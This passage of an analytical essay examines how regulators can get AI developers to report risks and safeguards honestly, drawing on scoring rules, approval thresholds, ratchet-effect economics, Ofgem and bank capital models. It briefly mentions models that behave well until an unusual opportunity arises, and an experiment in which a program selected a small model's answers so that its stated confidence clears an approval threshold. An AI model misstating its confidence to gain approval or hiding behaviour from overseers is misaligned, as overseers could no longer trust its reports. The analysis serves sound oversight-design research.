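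Ofgem replaced the scheme with two mechanisms. One lets a company keep a larger share of its savings when Ofgem can independently estimate more of its costs, for instance from past spending or competitive bids. The other, the Business Plan Incentive, rewards or penalises companies for the cost and quality of their plans. Utility Week's *Networks penalised more than £140m over quality and cost of business plans* reports that in its first use Ofgem proposed penalties, capped at 2% of a company's spending allowance, for nearly all the companies in the sectors it was reviewing. Oxera (2025) describes the incentive as part of the following round of price controls too, so Ofgem evidently thinks it is worth keeping.

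An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than Ofgem, which knew what gas networks and electricity transmission companies had spent in earlier years but still didn't have an independent enough view of their costs. Few outsiders could estimate a new model's risk without the developer's help. Ofgem's response suggests that a regulator should build an independent estimate first and reward accuracy only where that estimate is good.

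### Rare disasters

Network costs arrive every year, but the AI disasters that matter most may never happen, so a payment schedule may not reveal how likely a developer thinks they are. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Under the incident fee with its original rates, it forecasts the median number of catastrophes, which is zero. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 10 also honestly forecasts zero, so the regulator can't tell the two apart.

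Raising the charge for an unforecast catastrophe doesn't help much. The developer with the 1-in-1,000 risk would forecast one catastrophe only if the charge were about 500 times the fee for a forecast one. Even then, that developer would give the same answer as the one with the 1-in-10 risk, so the schedule would show only that the risk was above some cutoff.

Under a scoring rule, a forecaster states the probability itself. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is this score multiplied by a stake, the amount the forecaster would pay for being completely wrong. An honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, and misstating the probability by some amount raises the expected penalty by the stake times the square of that amount.

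For rare events, that square is tiny. With a stake of $1 billion, a developer that honestly reports a risk of 1 in 1,000 expects to pay $999,000. If it reports zero, it expects to pay $1 million, so lying costs it only $1,000, a millionth of the stake. If reporting zero also avoided a delay worth $500 million, the stake would have to exceed $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output, for the honest report to be cheaper.

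A logarithmic score is much harsher on false reassurance. If the event happens, the penalty grows without limit as the reported probability approaches zero, so a developer that had to pay it would not report exactly zero. But the developer could still report one in a million. For an honest report to be worth $500 million more than that one, the penalty after a catastrophe would have to exceed $1 trillion.

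No developer could pay that penalty. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, however large the penalty. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is at most $100 million, which is less than the $500 million it gains by avoiding delay. No scoring formula can get around this limit, because a penalty due only after a catastrophe falls on a company that may already be bankrupt. The regulator may also be in no condition to collect it.

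### Scoring near misses and test results

A regulator can instead score forecasts of events that happen often enough to check. For example, before an outside team tests a model, the developer could forecast what share of a set of hacking challenges the model will solve, or how many serious jailbreaks the team will find in a month. After release, the developer could forecast how often its monitors will stop the model from taking a prohibited action.

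Lying about a model's expected test results costs a developer much more than lying about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Astra solved 38% of the hacking challenges that Irregular gave it. Under a squared-error score with a stake of $100 million, a developer that expected this result but forecast 20% would lose about $3.3 million on average. With the same stake, calling a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe impossible would cost it $100 on average.

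Scoring developers' forecasts of outside test results would also discourage them from avoiding bad news. A developer that hasn't tested its model properly can't predict what a competent outsider will find, so on average it pays more than one that has. Under a disclosure rule, by contrast, a developer can benefit from not knowing. The scheme works only if the outsiders choose the tests and have a large enough budget to draw out the model's abilities. Otherwise, the developer can safely forecast that they will find little.

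Near misses are harder to score than test results because the developer usually sees them first, so a penalty on near misses can easily end up punishing developers for reporting them. A regulator could score only events that outsiders record. Alternatively, it could keep incident reports from affecting any payment, but then developers would lose the incentive to forecast well.

The larger difficulty is estimating the risk of a rare event from the frequency of a common one. Even with an honest forecast of how many jailbreaks to expect, the reviewer must still judge how likely one of them is to lead to a pandemic. The record may be misleading if the worst danger comes from a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity. Even so, reasoning from honest figures about the model would be better than having to guess those as well.

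### When the same estimate decides approval

So far, the developer has cared only about its score. At a deployment gate, it also wants approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two aims conflict. The paper is about AI agents that state their confidence before acting and need approval if it is low, but the mathematics applies equally well to a company seeking permission to release a model.

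Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its safeguards will survive a set of outside attacks after release, but the reviewer requires 95%. The stake in the squared-error score is $1 billion, and release is worth $500 million to the developer. Reporting 95% instead of 90% adds 0.05² × $1 billion, or $2.5 million, to the expected penalty, which is far less than the value of release. A developer gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than the stake multiplied by the square of the gap between its true estimate and the threshold. The stake here would have to exceed $200 billion to keep the developer honest.

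If the chance of approval rises gradually with the estimate, rather than abruptly, the developer exaggerates less. But it still exaggerates as long as a slightly higher estimate makes approval more likely. Only an approval rule that ignores the estimate preserves the score's incentive to report honestly.

A reviewer who expects exaggeration can raise the threshold to allow for it. Suppose the true standard is 70% and the stake is $12.5 billion. A developer will then exaggerate by at most 20 points to win approval worth $500 million. If the reviewer asks for 90%, developers whose true confidence is at least 70% will report 90% or more and pass, while the rest won't find it worthwhile to exaggerate enough to pass. The reviewer approves the right models, but a developer that reports 90% could have a true confidence anywhere from 70% to 90%. The adjustment also works only if release is worth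 the same to every developer and the reviewer knows that value.

High standards leave the reviewer little room to raise the threshold. If the true standard is 95%, the reviewer can raise the threshold by at most five points, so the stake must be at least $200 billion. At 99%, the stake must be at least $5 trillion. Scoring therefore fails soonest where society would want the most confidence before a release.

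Energy companies noticed a related problem in an early version of Ofgem's replacement scheme, which would have classed a plan's costs as poor if they were more than 4% above Ofgem's view. Ofgem reports that companies complained that two nearly identical forecasts could be treated very differently. One company added that a firm already expecting to exceed 4% would face no further penalty for inflating its plan heavily.

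Detecting the exaggeration afterwards takes many observations. Lovén and colleagues show that the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exaggeration's size. By their formula, detecting a ten-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about 600 comparable forecasts, while detecting a one-point exaggeration takes about 60,000. An AI agent may make that many decisions in a week, but a company releases only a few major models a year.

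Lovén and colleagues also tested their theory on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using 100 questions. A program collected up to 32 answers to each question, each with a measure of the model's confidence, and picked the one with the best combined payoff for accuracy and for clearing an approval threshold. With no reward for approval, picking from 32 answers cut the squared error by about half compared with taking a single answer. Adding a large reward for approval made the error 41% higher than it was without one. On questions where the model's true success rate was below the threshold of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had confidence within 0.1 above it, compared with 19% when the program didn't choose between answers. An approval threshold produces the same bunching in company reports. But the program was built to maximise the payoff, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't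 show how a company's staff would behave.

The paper proposes two remedies. One is to have the estimate made by someone who has the same information as the developer but gains nothing from approval. That person's errors matter most near the threshold, where a small mistake can lead to the approval of a model that should have been rejected. The other is to fix the approval rule in advance and enforce truthful reporting, with hard cases going to a trusted decision-maker. For AI companies, this second remedy largely assumes that the problem is already solved, since a regulator that could enforce truthful reporting wouldn't need a score.

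Earlier theorists found a third way, which is to decide partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecaster says, and to adjust the scores accordingly. Lovén and colleagues point out that this method can't be used when the forecaster gains from approval itself rather than from payments the designer controls. It would also be a poor idea for dangerous models, because the regulator would have to release some of them at random.

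### Making developers bet on their own models

A regulator could also stop asking for an estimate and let developers reveal their confidence by deciding whether to enter the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that ties how much it can earn to how its model performs on the regulator's evidence. A developer that expects its model to do too badly to recover the fee stays out.

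The simplest licence is a pass-or-fail test. A weak test can make it worthwhile to submit an unsafe model, as in the earlier example of a $10 million test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. The regulator can respond by raising the fee, to at least $25 million in that example. However, a higher fee also drives out developers of safe models if the test often fails those models by mistake.

The paper's main result is an exact condition for when some set of licences can keep out every developer that breaks a rule and keep in every developer that follows it. This is possible only if any random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rule. (Mathematically, the set of non-compliant patterns of evidence must be closed and convex.)

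Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a model must score above 75% on each of two safety tests. Model A scores 60% and 100%, and Model B scores 100% and 60%, so both fail. A developer that sends each query to A or B with equal probability scores 80% on both tests and passes. This mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of A's and B's, so licences that make both A and B unprofitable also make the mixture unprofitable, even though it passes. The regulator must either exclude the mixture or let in at least one of the failing models.

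This is awkward for AI safety, where rules are often checklists covering biology, hacking and other dangers. A rule based on an average avoids the problem, but it lets a very good result on one danger make up for a bad result on another. For catastrophic risks, it would usually be better to turn away some compliant models instead.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that developers know how their models will perform on the evidence and enter only if they expect to make money, that a licence's value is limited, and that the regulator has described the forbidden behaviour correctly. The paper acknowledges that real developers may misjudge their chances, dislike risk or coordinate with each other, and that entry fees may favour large companies. The evidence must also arrive while the regulator can still change what the developer earns. Failed safety tests can come early enough,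 but a catastrophe would come too late, so the developer's earnings depend on test results and the public still bears any risk that the tests miss.

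## The ratchet effect: when candour raises the next requirement

A payment schedule can make honesty worthwhile this year, but a firm also has to consider next year. The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back or conceal good performance because it will raise the next requirement. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an example that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. When pieceworkers in an American tyre factory pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. The workers then took care to earn no more than $7 a day, although they could have produced much more.

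### How much of the reward survives

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a firm that weighs the reward for doing well now against harder targets later. In a simple version, the firm earns $1 for each unit it produces above its target. Each year the planner moves the target a share k of the way towards the firm's actual output. The firm discounts future money at a rate r.

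If k is 30%, an extra unit this year earns $1 now but raises next year's target by 0.3 units, which costs the firm 30 cents. If output then returns to normal, the target gradually comes back down. It is still 0.21 units too high in the second year and 0.147 in the third. With r at 10%, those losses are worth about 27, 17 and 11 cents today, and the whole series adds up to 75 cents. In symbols, the firm loses

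k/(1+r) + k(1−k)/(1+r)² + k(1−k)²/(1+r)³ + … = k/(r+k)

of each dollar and keeps r/(r+k). Here it keeps a quarter, so a bonus of $1 motivates it no more than 25 cents would if the target never moved.

Legal requirements can be worse than this because they rarely come down. If the extra unit permanently raised the target by 0.3 units, the firm would lose 30 cents every year, a loss worth $3 today. It would have been $2 better off not producing the unit.

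### Why capable firms pretend to be weak

This calculation takes the planner's rule for revising targets as given. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) instead models a planner that makes no promises and uses whatever it learns. A firm is either capable or weak, and only the firm knows which. If a capable firm produces a lot in the first period, it earns more then but reveals that it is capable, and the planner sets terms for the second period that leave it no profit. If it produces only as much as a weak firm would, it keeps some profit in the second period.

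If pretending to be weak costs a capable firm $10 million now but preserves $15 million of later profit, the firm will pretend. If the planner raises the first bonus until pretending costs $20 million, the firm will reveal its ability. Planners may therefore have to pay more at the start than in a one-off deal, and sometimes the bonus needed is so large that they do better to let the capable firm hide it.

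*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proves that when firms' abilities vary over a continuous range, no first-period scheme makes every firm reveal its true ability. A firm at its most profitable level of effort loses almost nothing by doing slightly less, because profit is nearly flat at its peak. But if the regulator then thinks the firm is slightly less efficient than it is, the firm gains more later than it lost. For example, holding back by 1% might cost a firm $1,000 now and bring it $10,000 next year.

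A regulator could avoid the ratchet effect by committing to offer the same terms in both periods, whatever it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole doubt that it can make this commitment, because one administration can't bind the next. It's also reasonable for a regulator to want to use what it learned, since it would look negligent if it knew a safeguard was cheap and didn't require it.

In these models the firm knows its own ability from the start. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) instead considers a job whose difficulty neither side knows. If a worker secretly makes little effort and gets a poor result, the employer concludes that the job is hard and expects less in future. Similarly, developers and regulators often don't know how hard an AI safeguard is to build. A developer could assign two engineers to a safeguard for a month, report honestly that it didn't work,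 and leave the regulator believing that nobody could build it.

### Evidence from laboratories and workplaces

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested the theory with 159 participants in France, in a game about renting a food stand. Some played firms that owned a stand, others played talented workers who rented one, and a computer played the less talented workers. In a single round, talented workers earned the most by producing a lot, and in the main version they chose low output only about 4% of the time.

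The game then had a second stage, worth twice as much, in which the firm could raise the rent after seeing the worker's output. A talented worker could expect 92.5 points in total by producing little at first, but only 69 by producing a lot, because the firm would probably charge more later. Talented workers now chose low output at first 61% of the time. They were right to be wary, since firms charged the higher rent after 92% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones. Four of the 14 talented workers never learned this and always produced a lot.

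Competition almost removed the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers always produced a lot, because they could leave a firm that raised the rent. When there were two workers for each firm, talented workers produced a lot 88% of the time, since a worker who might not be rehired gains little by hiding talent. AI developers compete fiercely with each other, but this doesn't protect them the way competition between firms protected these workers, because a developer usually can't choose another regulator without giving up a market.

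People may learn to hide their ability sooner when they have more at stake. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a planning game. Players came to hide their ability only gradually, and never completely. They played more strategically from the start when the payments were five times larger. Describing the game as one between planners and firms had the same effect on managers, but little effect on students.

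Holding back can also do lasting damage. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) gave participants in Texas a real task and told some of them that high output would lower their later pay. These participants worked below their capacity, and afterwards they were less productive, probably because they had practised less. A developer that delays work on a safeguard to avoid a future requirement would also lose practice.

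The best evidence from a real workplace comes from the Chilean drinks company CCU. Before August 2016, supervisors in about half its sales operation set their own staff's goals. Some raised them sharply after good months and others hardly at all. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) compared salespeople whose goals had ratcheted to different degrees. Reducing the ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Moving from no ratcheting to some did twice as much harm as moving from an average amount to a high one. A regulator that raises its requirements only slightly after good performance could therefore still lose much of the benefit of promising restraint.

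Not every study finds the effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine years of surveys on senior managers' targets. Targets rose after a good year, as in other studies, but managers then found the new targets easier to meet, so they had little reason to regret doing well. A rising target discourages a firm only if it rises faster than the firm's ability to meet it, so a developer that has already built a safeguard may not mind a law requiring it.

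### Safeguards that become legal minimums

Karnofsky and others who promoted responsible scaling policies wanted safeguards to spread in this way. He hoped that if governments took AI risk seriously, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation. He later observed that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does, and that they care a lot about whether a practice would slow the industry.

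If that is right, a developer makes a safeguard more likely to become law by showing that it works. A developer that finds the safeguard a nuisance has a reason to hide that it works. Hiding it creates slack, meaning that the developer could do more than the regulator knows to ask for. This doesn't understate the model's risk, and may even make the model look more dangerous.

OpenAI gave regulators useful information of this sort when it reported how much computing power its monitoring for GPT-6 Astra used, even though the disclosure could lead to a new requirement. Regulators now know that such monitoring is possible and roughly how much computing power it takes. If regulators made it compulsory for every powerful model, OpenAI would have to pay for it even where it thought the monitoring was unnecessary.

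Developers have several reasons to be open about safeguards. Customers like safeguards, researchers want to publish, and a law that makes a safeguard compulsory hurts rivals that haven't built it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and suggested that it would make all companies spell out how they handle risks. These motives are strongest for the least burdensome safeguards. Developers are less likely to welcome one that slows development for everyone, so they are more likely to keep quiet about the most burdensome safeguards.

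### Thresholds that stay crossed

A developer that declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold usually takes on obligations for later models too. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and they were still in place nine months later. It had also published a report explaining why it believed they met its standard. When staff now propose exempting a customer or changing the classifiers, Karnofsky says, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in the report's next update. He welcomes this pressure, and for good reason, but it also means that a developer that declares a threshold crossed early is committed for longer.

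Suppose safeguards cost $40 million per model and a developer releases a model every two months. If the developer could delay the declaration for a year before the evidence became undeniable, it would save $240 million. A developer that released one model a year would save only $40 million. Frequent releases therefore strengthen the temptation to delay, even if each release matters less.

A regulator could reduce this burden by letting a developer withdraw a declaration when later evidence shows that the risk is low. That would make it easier to be cautious in doubtful cases such as Opus 4. But the developer would then have a reason to produce reassuring evidence, so someone else should run the tests that support a withdrawal.

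### Holding developers to their own promises

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Making these promises binding changes which ones a developer wants to make. SB 53 penalises falling short but, unlike the Soviet bonus scheme, doesn't reward ambition, so a developer that considered only the law would promise as little as it allows.

Anthropic's response fits this prediction. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, where California couldn't enforce them.

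One case doesn't show how developers in general will respond. A careful lawyer would separate legal duties from a policy that the company often revises. Legal frameworks also aren't weaker in every respect, since OpenAI's framework for the Californian and European rules covers much smaller disasters than its *Preparedness Framework* does.

Fear of being held to a promise can lead people to promise less, even when no law would enforce it. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first scaling policy if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. He said this while defending such a loosening, but he helped design these policies, so his account carries some weight.

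The natural solution is for someone other than the developer to set the minimum content. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An expert body could move faster than a legislature, but it would still learn much of what is feasible from developers, so the ratchet effect would remain.

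### When limits loosen instead

Some limits loosen rather than tighten as models approach them. OpenAI read its safeguard requirement narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

A developer that expects requirements to tighten after good performance hides what it can do. If it expects them to loosen instead, it has less need to hide anything, but also less reason to build the required safeguards in time. Outsiders can detect loosening by comparing two versions of a policy, whereas a hidden safeguard may leave no trace. The two problems also call for opposite promises from the regulator. Promising not to tighten a rule discourages concealment, and promising not to relax it discourages delay, but a regulator that made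 only the first promise could only weaken its rules.

A developer may loosen a limit because the limit was a mistake. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's higher requirements came from abstract views about what would make risk low, with too little thought about what was achievable. He thought waiting until the last possible moment to change them would send a worse signal. A revision is easier to trust when the developer proposes it while its models are still well below the limit. Anthropic's leaders already thought the next thresholds might be close, so the timing only partly answers the suspicion that the company changed the requirements to avoid having to meet them.

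### Fixing requirements for a set period

Regulators can weaken the ratchet by promising not to change a requirement for some time. The table uses the earlier formula to show how much this helps. It assumes that the firm discounts at 10% a year and keeps up its performance between revisions, and that each revision closes 30% of the gap.

| Time between revisions | Share of the reward that survives |
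|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% |
| 6 months | 14% |
| 1 year | 25% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 67% |

The periods that preserve most of the reward are far too long for AI. A two-year freeze starting in January 2025 would have spanned both Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's first Critical rating. Monthly revisions would keep up with the technology, but a developer would gain almost nothing by showing what it could do. Developers in a close race probably discount the future by much more than 10% a year, which would preserve more of the reward under shorter periods. At 100% a year, even annual revisions would preserve 77% of it.

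A better compromise is to keep the requirements for each capability threshold unchanged for a set period. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to monitor models at OpenAI's High level. The regulator could promise not to require it for other High models for two years, while immediately applying stricter rules to any model that reached Critical. The developer could then be open about its safeguards. However, it would still have a reason to deny that a model had reached Critical, and other High models would go without a proven safeguard for up to two years.

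Any such promise needs an exception for emergencies, but a broad exception would make the promise worthless. The regulator could limit the exception to evidence from incidents or outside tests, so that a developer's own good work never triggers a tighter rule. The regulator would also have to resist changing the terms midway, as Ofgem did. CCU made its new goals credible by writing them into labour contracts, but a government can usually change its own rules.

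### Comparing developers with each other

A regulator could instead base each developer's requirement on what the whole group achieves. Suppose five developers share a target that moves 30% of the way toward their average performance each year. If one developer improves by one unit, the average rises by only a fifth of a unit, so the developer loses 15% of its reward to higher targets instead of 75%. The regulator could eliminate the loss by leaving each developer's own results out of its target.

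Cardella and Depew found much the same in an experiment. When later pay depended on a group's combined output, participants hardly held back, because each hoped that the others would. But the ratchet effect returned when the group could talk beforehand. This is because when one developer improves, all five lose 15% each, or 75% together, so developers who agree to hold back face the same incentive as a single firm. Bhaskar notes that factory workers have enforced such agreements by punishing colleagues who produced too much.

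The few frontier AI developers have good reasons to talk to each other about safety, and a regulator that tried to keep them apart would make it harder to share safeguards and warnings. Comparisons are also difficult when models change within months. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability has nobody to be compared with, and Karnofsky points out that it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, especially those they use only internally. Even a perfect comparison would show only which developer was safest, and all of them could still be running an unacceptable risk.

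### Rewarding developers that go first

The most direct remedy is to reward the developer that first shows a safeguard is feasible. If future requirements take away three-quarters of the usual reward, the regulator has to offer four times as much to restore the original incentive. Either a prize or a guaranteed place at the front of the review queue could do this. Where a delay costs $500 million, saving even a little time might be worth more to a developer than a large prize.

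Rewards also give developers a reason to exaggerate. A developer could present a safeguard that works in a demonstration but fails against a determined attacker, and the regulator would then impose it on everyone. Proper testing takes time, and a safeguard may no longer suit the newest models by the time the results arrive. The regulator could pay part of the reward at once and the rest after outsiders have attacked the safeguard for several months. The developers with the largest safety teams would still win most of the money, so the scheme would subsidise the companies that need it least.

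### The case for a rising floor

A law that leads to some concealment may still be better than no law. Suppose one of five developers discovers a useful safeguard. Without a law, it uses the safeguard openly and the other four do nothing. If the law makes any proven safeguard compulsory, the discoverer might hide it and leave it unused half the time, but all five would use it the other half. On average, 2.5 developers would use the safeguard instead of one. The discoverer would have to hide it more than 80% of the time for the law to do worse than no law, and even the talented workers in the food-stand game hid their ability only 61% of the time.

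That comparison favours the law too much in some ways. Rivals might copy a good safeguard voluntarily, and developers might stop looking for new ones if every discovery became an obligation. A law can also spread a poor choice. Karnofsky supports Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics, but is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. If a regulator had quickly made it compulsory, every developer would have had to adopt it despite that doubt.

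The argument for raising the minimum requirement over time is strongest when the danger is severe, many developers lack the safeguard, and the regulator can find out for itself what is feasible. If a government laboratory builds and tests its own safeguards, the regulator doesn't have to wait for a developer to reveal one. Developers then have much less to gain by hiding which safeguards they can build, because the requirement will rise anyway.

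## Banks that measure their own risk

Banking is the best-measured parallel to AI developers' risk reports. A bank must fund part of its business with capital, money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier banks need more capital, and regulators have long let large banks calculate much of their risk with their own models. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowing does, so a low risk estimate saves it money. But a bank makes or loses money every day, so researchers can compare its predictions with its actual results.

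### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Banks measure their trading risk with value at risk, a loss they should exceed on only a given share of days. A bank with a one-day, 99% value at risk of $100 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. A day when losses exceed this amount is called an exception. An accurate model has about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

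The Basel Committee, which agrees international banking standards, used exceptions to penalise low estimates. A bank's capital charge was its ten-day value at risk multiplied by a number from 3 to 4, which depended on how many exceptions it had in the previous year (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*). The last column below shows the charge for a bank that reports a ten-day value at risk of $80 million.

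| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | Charge ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 240 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 272 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 280 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 292 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 300 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 308 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 320 |

Suppose the bank's true figure is $100 million. If it reports honestly, its charge is $300 million. If it reports $80 million, the charge falls to $240 million. Assuming its returns follow a normal distribution, its losses will then exceed its estimate on about 3.1% of days, so it will have about eight exceptions a year. After a full year, that typically raises the multiplier to 3.75 and brings the charge back to $300 million, the same as an honest bank's. But the fifth exception arrives on average only after seven or eight months, and until then the bank holds $60 million less capital than an honest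 bank.

The understating bank also has about a 10% chance of four or fewer exceptions in a year, which would leave its charge at $240 million. An honest bank has about an 11% chance of five or more, which would raise its charge. Even with 250 results a year, a stricter test would catch more understatement but also punish more honest banks.

A worse flaw is that the multiplier stops at 4. A bank that reported $50 million would have about 31 exceptions a year, but its charge would be only $200 million. If the multiplier were the only penalty, any report below $75 million would permanently give the bank a lower charge than an honest report. But in extreme cases regulators can also suspend a Red-zone bank's model and impose a punitive standard formula. Even in the Yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound. The multiplier therefore works only because supervisors can stop accepting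 the bank's estimate.

A penalty schedule that induces banks to report their risk truthfully would charge more to a bank that had claimed to be safer. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) derives such a schedule for a bank whose investment may fail. If the bank is risk-neutral, has a 10% chance of failure, and would save $1 million by reporting less risk, the penalty after failure must be at least $10 million higher for the lower report. The Basel rule instead multiplies the reported figure, so among Red-zone banks, the one that reported the least risk has the lowest capital requirement.

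### Exceptions when capital is short

Begley and colleagues collected value-at-risk figures and exceptions by hand from the filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 497 bank-quarters from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Accurate models would have produced about 0.63. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close enough to that figure that the banks look honest overall.

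Begley and colleagues asked whether banks had more exceptions when they were short of capital. Such a bank may take bigger risks, but if it reported honestly, it would raise its value at risk and still have exceptions on 1% of days. Frequent exceptions therefore point to a bad estimate rather than a risky portfolio. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them in the same quarter. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. They calculate that understating risk by 20%, as in the example above, would produce roughly the same increase.

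The savings were large enough to matter. In 2008 these banks' average capital charge for trading was about $1.7 billion, roughly half what they paid in dividends.

An innocent explanation is that some banks entered the financial crisis with bad models and lost capital at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the jump in scrutiny between the Green and Yellow zones. Banks with three exceptions in the past three quarters should have models of about the same quality as banks with four, but their incentives differ. A bank with three can expect one more and still stay Green, so it has a strong reason to report cautiously. A bank with four can expect to end up in the Yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose by understating its risk.

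Banks on the Yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 on the Green side. Among banks close to the line, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a bank with several recent exceptions may simply still have a bad model. The rise in exceptions on the Yellow side was larger for banks with low capital, and this difference disappeared when the researchers drew the line at three, five or six exceptions instead. This is stronger evidence, because bad models alone seem unlikely to produce that pattern. But only 24 of the observations were on the Yellow side, so the test is weak evidence by itself.

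The main result also comes mostly from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero after allowing for differences between banks and quarters. Banks' estimates were least reliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less capital went with 4.35 more exceptions.

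The timing of the penalty may explain why. A bank that understates its risk during a crisis saves capital when capital is hardest to raise, and faces the penalty later, when raising capital may be easy. An AI developer about to lose its lead to a rival would value a delayed penalty in the same way. Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank understated its risk. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would help distinguish understatement from a shock that nobody foresaw.

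### Several banks, one loan

Researchers can also detect bias before losses occur by comparing several estimates of the same risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, did this with large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank had to give regulators its estimate of the borrower's chance of default. These estimates should have been similar because the borrower was the same.

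An earlier version of the study, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compares 15 banks' estimates with the median for each loan, using 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. A bank's estimated default probability was 0.07 points lower for each percentage point by which its main capital ratio was lower.

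These small differences add up to a lot of capital. The gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point across their loan portfolios. On a typical loan, cutting the estimated chance of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the capital a bank needs by about a sixth.

Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by banks with little capital being permanently more optimistic or more comfortable with risk. The bias was also greater on larger and riskier loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and on loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information. The estimates of banks with low capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests these banks set their prices using information they left out of their reports to regulators.

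Because the study measures disagreement between banks rather than error, it can't show which banks were right. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) looked at defaults in Germany, where some loans fell under banks' own models and others under a standard formula. According to Plosser and Santos, it used firms that had at least one loan of each kind from the same bank. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under their own models, but those loans were more likely to default. Because the borrowers were the same, this is hard to attribute to differences between customers.

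### Small choices inside the model

A bank can get a low risk figure without falsifying anything, because it chooses how many years of market history to use, how to simulate future prices and how to estimate losses over ten days. Experts can reasonably disagree about each choice. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a more lenient simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator but had higher actual risk.

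A bank's value at risk should rise after markets have been volatile, but Begley and colleagues also found that it rose less at banks that were short of capital. They suspect these banks used their discretion to assume calmer markets. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main result.

Penalties didn't do much to improve the models. Sizova studied when 19 banks reported changing their models between 2002 and 2016. The banks were slightly more likely to switch to models that implied higher capital requirements, but the new models performed worse. After American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions.

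Sizova also warns that Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the financial crisis, halves the penalties for exceptions. But the reforms also halve the starting multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty still adds a third to the charge.

Staff can distort an estimate for their own reasons too. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that decided on loans using a computer score based only on factual information about the applicant. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. When an application missed the cut-off, officers tended to change the data and re-enter it until the application passed. The researchers saw this when they compared applications on either side of the cut-off, and again when the bank moved the cut-off. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, so the officers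 weren't just correcting typing errors.

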